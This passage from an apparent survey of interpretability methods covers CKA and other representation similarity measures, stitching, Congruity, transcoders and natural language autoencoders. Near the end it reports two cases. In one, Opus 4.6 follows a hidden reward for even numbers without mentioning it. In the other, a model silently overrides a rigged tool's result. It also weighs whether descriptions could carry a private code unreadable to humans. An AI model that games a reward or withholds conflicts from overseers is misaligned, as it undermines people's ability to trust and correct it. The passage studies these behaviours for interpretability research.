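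Linear CKA also favors high-variance features, because it weights each match by the product of the feature's variances in the two networks. If two networks each devote 50 percent of their variance to a shared easy feature and 5 percent to a shared hard one, the easy feature adds 100 times as much to the numerator. Calibrating the score against shuffled data can't correct this, because the match on the easy feature is real and still scores above the shuffled baseline.

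Lampinen and colleagues argue that a metric that ignored variance wouldn't solve the problem either, because many directions contain only noise. In their small network, at most two dimensions can affect the two outputs. Interventions give stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools that favour high-variance features, so they may never test low-variance ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from a full account of the system's behaviour and looking for the parts that the known features fail to explain. In the small network, this would soon show that the easy feature doesn't influence one of the two outputs. A language model does far too many things for anyone to complete such an account, though one may be feasible for a narrow task.

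Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. A system can therefore use a feature systematically even though no simple readout can find it. The encrypted and ordinary versions carry out the same calculation, but the geometry of their internal states need not be similar. The example shows that this is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is in trained models. Lampinen and colleagues note that the method is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems tend towards simpler formats.

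Comparing representations can still be useful. The easy features it finds do affect the output, and a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature resembles one trained only on the easy feature because the two networks share part of their computation. A high CKA score is therefore good evidence that two models have something in common, but not that they share everything important.

### Changing the score without changing the output

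A CKA score can also fall because of a change that the rest of the network ignores. Davari and colleagues analysed what happens when some of the inputs shift together. Take a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the rows where they are, with ρ at most one half, and move all the others a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

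ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/A × √PR

where m is the average of the rows that stayed in place, A is the average squared length of all the rows of X, and PR is the participation ratio of X. The limit is usually small because the gap between the two groups comes to dominate the copy's Gram matrix, whether or not the original had any such division. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, the shift has no effect on anything the network computes afterwards.

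Moving a single row far enough has the same effect. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a row of typical length before the move, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the row moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 rows are identical. Outliers can also raise scores. Davari and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Nguyen and colleagues traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

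One experiment used a network trained to sort photographs into ten classes. The researchers took the activations for 10,000 images in the last layer before the output and found the linear boundaries that best separated the classes. They then moved the activations for one class further away from the rest without crossing a boundary. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, even though the same linear classifier was more than 90 percent accurate on both.

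In another experiment, the network itself was retrained to keep its original outputs while reaching chosen CKA scores between its layers. The original network was 85.9 percent accurate, compared with 85.5 percent for a version with CKA raised between all its layers and 85.4 percent for one with CKA lowered. Retraining could also make the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy no lower than 85.3 percent. In the version with raised scores, the training had moved the representations of a set of images from one class away from the rest, much as the theory would suggest.

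CKA measures geometry, and the geometry really had changed, so its score ought to change too. A change in CKA therefore isn't by itself evidence of a change in what the network computes. Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to discredit the measure, and that many applications may never encounter some of these shifts. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from public collections.

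Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and plotting the activations, which would reveal a displaced cluster. Recalculating the score without the longest rows also helps, because one row can control the result. When Davari and colleagues shifted one of two artificial clusters, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel (bandwidth 0.2 times the median distance) was unaffected. But RBF CKA with that bandwidth matched fewer layers in Kornblith and colleagues' test.

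### What follows from a calibrated score

Suppose a researcher compares a layer's activations on a set of texts with a table of concept values for the same texts, and gets a calibrated CKA of 0.3. This shows that the table and the activations arrange the texts more similarly than expected by chance. It does not mean that the concepts account for 30 percent of what the layer represents, because the score depends on how much variance each concept has.

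With enough inputs, a low CKA score can establish a match beyond reasonable doubt, just as a high one can. The question feature in the earlier example scored 0.11. With four inputs, that is below the average shuffled score, so calibration would reduce it to 0. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, the average shuffled score would be about 0.001, so the calibrated score would stay close to 0.11.

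Calibration also doesn't show which concept is responsible for a CKA score. If all the French texts in a sample are also long, a column for French will match the activations even if the layer represents only length. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs with A and sometimes with B, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents A or "A or B". The paper concludes that methods based on covariance can't distinguish between these possibilities, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

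Choosing texts more carefully can rule out specific alternative explanations. A researcher could add short French texts and long English ones, then shuffle only among texts of similar length. Every null score would then include the effect of length, so a calibrated score above 0 would be evidence of something more than length. That could still be another property that correlates with French in those texts, and the model might not use it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

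## Other measures for comparing representations

CKA is one of many similarity scores, which differ mainly in which changes to a representation don't affect the score. The four-input example included the representations (3e, h) and (e, 3h), where e records the language of an input and h records whether it is a question. Both contain the same two features in different proportions. Their CKA is 0.22, while their scores on other measures range from −0.38 to 1.

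In the formulas below, X and Y are centred and have one row per input. Shuffling the rows of one matrix gives a null baseline for any of these scores, as it does for CKA.

### Measures that ignore stretching

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), as mentioned earlier, looks for a pair of weighted sums, Xw and Yv, that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until one representation has no directions left. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Mixing or stretching the columns of X with any invertible matrix leaves the same weighted sums to choose from, so the score doesn't change. The example pair scores 1, because e and h are weighted sums of the columns in both representations.

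Linear CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation from CCA if X and Y have the same width and we first transform each so that its columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance. CCA therefore counts every direction equally, which prevents a strong feature from hiding a weak one but gives noise as much influence as any feature. CCA scores can also be high by chance. If X and Y each have d linearly independent columns, the mean squared correlation averages d/(n − 1) over all shuffles of the n texts in one matrix, which is 0.82 for d = 4,096 and n = 5,000.

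Two variants are meant to limit the influence of noise. Singular value CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping just enough to explain 99 percent of the total. This cut-off can change the score abruptly. The pair (9e, h) and (e, 9h) scores 1, because the weaker feature has 1.2 percent of the variance and is kept. The weaker feature has just under 1 percent in (10e, h) and (e, 10h), so SVCCA keeps only e from the first and only h from the second, and the score drops to 0.

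Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted average:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨Xwᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here xⱼ is column j of X, the angle brackets are a dot product, and each Xwᵢ has length one. A correlation gets more weight if its Xwᵢ resembles the columns of X. These weights are based only on comparisons with the columns of X, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

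Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear map from X can explain:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

The minimum is over all matrices W. This measure also depends on the order of X and Y, which helps when checking an interpretation. If X contains activations and Y contains concept values, R² measures how well a linear readout can recover the concepts, much as a probe would. Swapping X and Y gives the share of the activations' variance that the concepts account for. In the example, R² is 1 for predicting h from the activations (3e, h) and 0.1 in the other direction, because h accounts for 10 percent of the activations' variance. CKA is 0.11 in either order, so it doesn't measure the two separately.

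If X has n − 1 or more independent columns, it can fit any Y perfectly. Researchers therefore need to fit W on some texts and calculate R² on others. They often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

### Measures that preserve distances

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection Q. It finds the Q that brings X closest to Y and measures the gap that remains:

min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σ sᵢ

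The sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY, the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Researchers usually scale X and Y to norm 1 first. The squared distance then runs from 0 to 2, and Σ sᵢ is a similarity score from 0 to 1. The example pair scores 0.6. This is higher than its CKA because the numerator of CKA adds the squares of the singular values, which gives the largest ones more weight.

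Williams and colleagues turned this score into an angle, arccos(Σ sᵢ), which they call an angular shape metric. The angle obeys the triangle inequality, so two models that are each within 10 degrees of a third must be within 20 degrees of each other. For example, the representation (e, h) is 45 degrees from both e and h, which are 90 degrees from each other. The arccosine of a CKA score also obeys this inequality, though the raw score does not.

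Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates the distances between inputs in the two representations:

RSA = corr(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖) over all pairs i < j

The choice of correlation can change the sign of the RSA score. In the representation (3e, h), a French question is 2 units from a French statement, 6 from an English question and 6.3 from an English statement. In (e, 3h), the first two distances swap. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.38, while a rank correlation is 0.5. Many studies replace the distance with the correlation between two rows, which makes the score also depend on the choice of axes. The 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues therefore lists RSA in its usual form as sensitive to rotation.

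Neighbour scores ignore most distances. Let N(i) be the set of the k inputs closest to input i:

shared neighbours = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

After a random shuffle, any other input has probability k/(n − 1) of being among the k neighbours of i in Y. The average score is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of how wide the representations are or how their variance is distributed. This is an advantage over CKA, but the score depends on k. The example pair scores 0 for k = 1, because the closest input to a French question is a French statement in one representation and an English question in the other. It scores 1 for k = 2. A neighbour score can also be badly misleading as a measure of interpretability. In one case, an untrained sparse autoencoder scored higher than trained ones.

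### Running one model on another's activations

None of these measures involves running the layers that come next. Model stitching does. A researcher takes the first i layers of model A and the layers of model B after layer j, and joins them with a map T:

stitched model(x) = B₍after j₎(T(A₍up to i₎(x)))

Only T is trained, and both models stay frozen. T is usually a matrix plus an offset. The training target can be the correct labels, B's outputs, or B's own activations at layer j. The score is the stitched model's accuracy or its agreement with B. A high score means that B's later layers can use A's activations after a simple transformation.

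| Measure | Changes it ignores | Score for (3e, h) and (e, 3h) | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | 0.22 | Are the inputs arranged alike along the strongest directions? |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | Do the same directions exist, at any strength? |
| SVCCA | Rotation, overall scale | 1 | The same, leaving out the weakest directions |
| PWCCA | Overall scale | 1 | The same, favouring directions prominent in X |
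| Procrustes, norm 1 | Rotation, overall scale | 0.6 | How closely do the activations match after a rotation? |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | Rotation, overall scale | −0.38 or 0.5 | Are the same pairs of inputs close and far apart? |
| Shared neighbours | Rotation, overall scale | 0 (k = 1), 1 (k = 2) | Do inputs have the same closest companions? |
| Linear predictivity | Any invertible map of X; rotation and overall scale of Y | 1 | Can a linear readout recover Y from X? |
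| Stitching | Any invertible linear map, if T is optimal | Needs full models | Can B's later layers use A's activations? |

### Testing the measures against behaviour

These measures disagree, so researchers need independent evidence about which to use. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged them by sensitivity and specificity, as doctors judge diagnostic tests. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to changes that have no such effect.

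One test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, so corresponding layers should be similar. But under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA did better, distinguishing layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

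To test sensitivity, they deleted the directions of a layer one by one, starting with the least variance, and trained a probe to detect whether a film review was positive. They then checked how much they could delete before a measure registered a larger difference than that between two seeds. These are the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe started at 80 percent accuracy and chance was 50 percent:

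| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain the failure of CKA. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction i. When we compare a representation with a copy that has lost some directions, the scores are

CKA = √(Σ kept λᵢ² / Σ all λᵢ²)

Procrustes = √(Σ kept λᵢ / Σ all λᵢ)

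Suppose a representation has ten directions with variance 100 and 758 with variance 1. Comparing it with a copy that lacks the 758 low-variance directions gives a CKA of 0.996, a Procrustes score of 0.75, and a CCA of 0.01 when averaged over the original 768 directions. CKA can therefore miss the loss of low-variance directions, and CCA has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA gives too much weight to unimportant directions, and that retraining changes mostly these directions, while layers of the same network tend to pass them on to each other.

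Both tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter. For a stricter comparison, Ding and colleagues chose the best-performing model on some task from a collection as a reference, then measured how far every other model was from it in representation and in performance. A good measure should give distances that have a high rank correlation with the performance gaps.

| What varies | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
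|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The 100 models in the third row differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, yet their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. PWCCA did best on this test, so at least some of its sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in behaviour. Procrustes was close to the best measure on each of the first three tests, but no measure did well on the last two.

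*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, six tests, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three involve training groups of models in different ways, for instance on randomised labels or on data with an artificial cue that reveals the answer, and checking whether models score as more similar to others in their own group than to those in other groups. The last checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers grows.

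No measure was best in every setting. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. But ranking first only means that a measure did better than the others, as some results for BERT on film reviews show. In the two middle columns, 1 means that the measure separated the groups perfectly.

| Measure | Correlation with differences in predictions | Separates by randomised labels | Separates by artificial cue | Correlation with layer distance |
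|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The Jaccard version of the neighbour score divides the number of shared neighbours by the number in either set. Its score of 0.64 for artificial cues was the best of the 24 measures, whereas on an image network CKA and several others scored 1.00. This is discouraging for using similarity to test whether two language models rely on the same features. Small choices in preparation also mattered. Procrustes scored 0.86 at separating the BERT models by randomised labels without scaling the matrices to norm 1, and 0.49 with scaling.

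Klabunde and colleagues tested only the last layer before the output, in models trained as classifiers, so the rankings may not hold for the middle layers of a general language model. They also caution that models trained the same way may still work differently inside.

In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on an artificial language with nested structure. They found that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, including on new kinds of sentences, and that the results depended on which representation they compared.

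### When stitching is too forgiving

Stitching tests activations by using them. Early studies found that networks trained from different seeds, or with different objectives, could work together after stitching. But the map T only has to make the final answers correct, and it can do this even if the two models rely on different evidence, so stitching can still have the problems above.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. They trained model A on pictures in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. Without the pixel, A performed barely better than chance. They trained model B on the ordinary pictures. When they stitched A's deeper layers to the rest of B, the two models still scored as highly similar under standard stitching, whichever of the training targets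 they used. A likely reason is that A's deeper layers mostly encode the class it predicts, which T can easily translate into a form that B can use.

Their remedy changes the inputs used to train T:

1. Take a training image and record A's activations at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's activations nearly match the recorded ones. A can hardly tell the new image from the original.
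3. Train T on such images so that the stitched model reproduces what B does with them.
4. Test the stitched model on ordinary images.

If A and B rely on the same features, B should also respond similarly to the new image and the original. If A relies on only one pixel, the new image need not have much else in common with the original, and B's response to it won't be useful for training T. In the pixel experiment, agreement with B fell to chance. T's training targets must come from B. Training T on the correct labels instead did not remove the misleading result, because each new image keeps the label of its original.

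The method also made T much less likely to exploit cues that neither model had seen before. It revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial images that had looked alike under standard stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct similarity scores to compare with, so they relied on sanity checks. They studied only image classifiers. Extending the method to language models would take some work, because text consists of discrete tokens that can't change gradually as pixels can.

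### When CKA must be high

The experiments don't show which scores must be high when two networks compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* proves that raw CKA need not be. For example, suppose two networks start with the same two-unit layer. In one, the first unit is replaced by M copies that split its outgoing weight equally, and in the other, the second unit is replaced in the same way. The networks still compute the same function, and a linear map converts either layer into the other without error. But by the earlier formula for stretched representations, their CKA is only 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for 100.

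The implication does hold in the other direction. If linear CKA is close enough to 1, then a rotation and a single change of scale must bring the two representations close together, so Procrustes similarity and linear predictivity must be high as well. The paper's bound implies that the share of variance left unexplained is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA) / PR)

where PR is the participation ratio of the target representation, and r is the rank of the difference between the two scaled Gram matrices, which is less than the number of inputs. This guarantee is weak until CKA is almost perfect. With 1,000 texts and a participation ratio of 50, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees an R² of only about 0.37, while 0.9999 guarantees 0.94. Actual fits can be much better than the guarantee.

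The paper also defines a corrected CKA, which removes the effects of duplicated, rescaled and redundant units. If linear maps convert one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of the units, the corrected score must be 1. The score approaches 1 as the fit improves. Another theorem shows that if two minimal networks, which have no redundant units, match up to a linear map at a late layer, they generally match at earlier layers too, down to individual units. In transformers, this applies to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to the columns of the residual stream, so there is little reason to match those columns one by one.

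It is uncertain how much of this applies to trained models. The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, linear predictivity tracks behaviour better than raw CKA or RSA. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which *Contravariance Theory* attributes to the randomised networks in the study's sample. This explanation is reasonable, but the paper leaves testing it to future work. The paper also leaves open whether real networks are close to minimal. Language models can often still perform a task after researchers disable many of their parts, which suggests that they aren't minimal for any single task.

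### Comparing interpretations without stating them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm, without first identifying it. A similarity score alone isn't enough, because nobody knows how high it must be to show that the algorithms match. Their method, Congruity, first measures how much a model's representation can vary while its algorithm stays the same.

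They count two interpretations as equivalent if any model that implements one also implements the other. Comparing whole sets of implementations avoids a difficulty with comparing single ones, which is that several interpretations can fit the same model. Congruity approximates this comparison in four steps:

1. In each model, find components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those components to make two variants of each model, A and A′ from one and B and B′ from the other.
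3. Score one point if A is at least as close to A′ as to B, and one point if B is at least as close to B′ as to A. Closeness depends on how well each representation linearly predicts the other.
4. Repeat this n times, add up the points to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the representations contain no information about which model a variant came from, a model's own variant is closer in about half the comparisons, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer 90 percent of the time, the score is 0.2.

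The formula can give a perfect score to two models that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of A barely differ, while those of B are spread widely around them, so that each variant of B is closer to A than to another variant of B. A then scores a point every time and B never does, so s = n, which gives a perfect score. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal such cases.

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms start by sorting the list, and one of those four then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it that had to follow the same steps, with two to six layers and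 widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy was of little use for telling which algorithm a model used.

Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between sorting algorithms and those that look for duplicates. This suggests that congruity can detect partial similarity, since the sorting algorithms share only their first step. The models also varied widely in size, so the scores are unlikely to merely reflect architecture.

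Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained models on a well-studied task. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John hands someone a drink, and it has to supply the missing name, Mary. Earlier work had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one set of components for this, and that models in the Pythia family use a different set at every size. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads that play no part in the task with their outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They compared the representations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families.

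This agrees with the earlier findings, but it is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, which could partly explain the low score between families. A stronger test would compare two models from one family that solve the task differently, or models from different families that solve it in the same way. The paper also doesn't explain why two pairs from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, had raised congruity.

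Measuring congruity depends on knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task. Finding some of these parts is easier than finding the smallest set of parts that matter. But if a researcher alters a component that does matter, the model's variants may no longer share an algorithm. The variants then become less similar to each other, which can make a different model seem similar by comparison. If the alterations are too slight, each model's variants stay almost identical, and even two models with the same algorithm can score 0. The choice of alterations also determines the level of detail at which the method compares algorithms.

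Congruity is appealing in practice because an interpretation of a small model could stand in for one of a large model. On the sentence task, for example, Congruity indicates that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B share an interpretation, so a researcher could study the smaller one. But the score doesn't show what that interpretation is, so the researcher still has to find it and test it by other means.

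## Reconstruction scores and written descriptions of activations

Similarity scores compare two representations as wholes. Reconstruction scores test whether an interpretation contains enough information to rebuild each activation.

### Explained variance and loss after substitution

Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation over the test texts. The usual score is

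explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where both sums run over all the activations tested. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. Because each activation has to match its own reconstruction, the score catches some errors that CKA misses. Halving a perfect reconstruction of centred activations leaves CKA at 1 but lowers explained variance to 0.75.

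Explained variance still favours strong features. In the four-input example, the first number of each activation is ±3, depending on the language, and the second is ±1, depending on whether the input is a question. A reconstruction that keeps only the language has a squared error of 1 on each input. Each activation's squared distance from the average is 10, so explained variance is 0.9.

Suppose the model's task is to classify whether the input is a question, and its later layers compute the probability of "yes" as 1/(1 + e^(−4x₂)). The original activations give 0.98 for questions and 0.02 for statements, but in the reconstruction x₂ is always 0, which gives 0.5 for both.

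To detect such failures, researchers put x̂ in place of x while the model runs and let the later layers continue. They can then measure the drop in accuracy, or the shift in output probabilities from p to q, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q). Another option uses the model's loss L, the average of −log(probability of the correct answer):

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_reconstruction) / (L_baseline − L_original)

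The baseline replaces every activation with the average one, or with zeros. In the example, the original loss is 0.02, and both the baseline and the language-only reconstruction have a loss of 0.69.

| Reconstruction keeps | Explained variance | Accuracy | KL divergence | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.9 | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Question only | 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A poor baseline can make a reconstruction look better than it is when the score is loss recovered. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the reconstruction recovers 97 percent of the loss, even though the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a quarter. An average over ordinary text can also hide that the model has completely lost a skill that few of the texts require. High reconstruction scores also don't show that the parts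 of an interpretation are right, since sparse autoencoders can explain most of the variance and still miss the true features.

### Matching the output by another route

A replacement that works on one set of texts can fail on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on controlled tasks that included balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' representations with methods such as clustering and dimensionality reduction. The simplified models consistently matched the originals better on data like the training set than on data that differed from it systematically. Sometimes the original model performed well on the new data and the simplified one failed. In other cases the simplified model did better than the original, which is also unfaithful, because a faithful account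 has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

This can happen when a reconstruction discards a direction that barely varies across the training texts. Discarding it barely lowers explained variance on those texts, but the direction may vary a great deal on new ones, for example if it tracks how deeply brackets are nested and the new texts have deeper nesting.

Two systems can produce the same output for every possible input and still work differently. This matters for transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few learned directions. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, trace how the features affect one another, and treat the resulting circuit as a description of the original model.

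A small hand-built network shows how that description can be wrong. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), u₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), u₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), u₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

y = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1)

The sum u₁ + u₂ is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match, and u₃ + u₄ does the same for c and d. So y is 1 only when both pairs differ.

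A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations for which y is 1, and wrote the answer directly to the final output. The transcoder had therefore replaced a two-step calculation with a sum of one-step lookups. Cutting the connection between the layers of the real network stops it from computing the answer, but the transcoder's circuit implies that the second layer does not need the first layer's results. Transcoders that could write only to their own layer recovered both steps.

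Training encourages the shortcut because the sparsity penalty applies to active features and increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. Under one common penalty, a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers is penalized only twice as much as one that writes to a single layer, while four separate features would be penalized four times as much.

There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Single-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these features changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer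 transcoder had no such features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The toy network is stronger evidence because nobody knows the correct explanation for Gemma.

### Reconstructing an activation from English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, apply the reconstruction test to written descriptions. An NLA consists of two models, both made from the model under study:

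1. The describing model is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes four or five short passages about that activation.
2. The rebuilding model is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into x̂.

The rebuilding model learns by regression to reduce ‖x − x̂‖². The describing model learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on −‖x − x̂‖², so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

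This reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while explained variance went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also penalised the describing model for drifting too far from its earlier style. Training on the summaries alone gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

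These figures need a baseline, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides one for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. A rebuilding model trained to work from only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8. It also copied more than the standard version, with an average longest quotation of 11.2 tokens, against 2.8. The baseline doesn't transfer directly to Claude because the models differ, but it shows that copying recent words can account for much of a respectable score.

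Explained variance is also a poor guide to which NLA is more informative. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three Claude NLAs throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information. Differences between the underlying models complicate this comparison.

A high score could also come from a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered explained variance only slightly, so the rebuilding model seems to get most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the text.

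### Editing a description to change the output

In the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 wrote its rhyme. To test that description by intervention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the old and new descriptions through the rebuilding model. The difference between the two reconstructions gave a direction, Δ, which they added to the original activation:

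new x = x + α‖x‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test is to replace the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". In Haiku 3.5, the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Opus 4.6's rhyme may not have changed because the plan has more influence at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or isn't reconstructed accurately enough.

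Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a single token. Steering with the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction, even though the edit only changed the described consequence of giving an even number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

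Two other cases came from checks before the release of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, so the team suspected faulty training data and then found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. In the other case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and a separate analysis of how SAE features influenced the output supported this.

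Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also make false claims about the input at a "substantial" rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones, so the researchers advise looking for repeated themes. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

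### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that lists words on which an activation occurs, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case deleting the claim wouldn't change the reconstruction score. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

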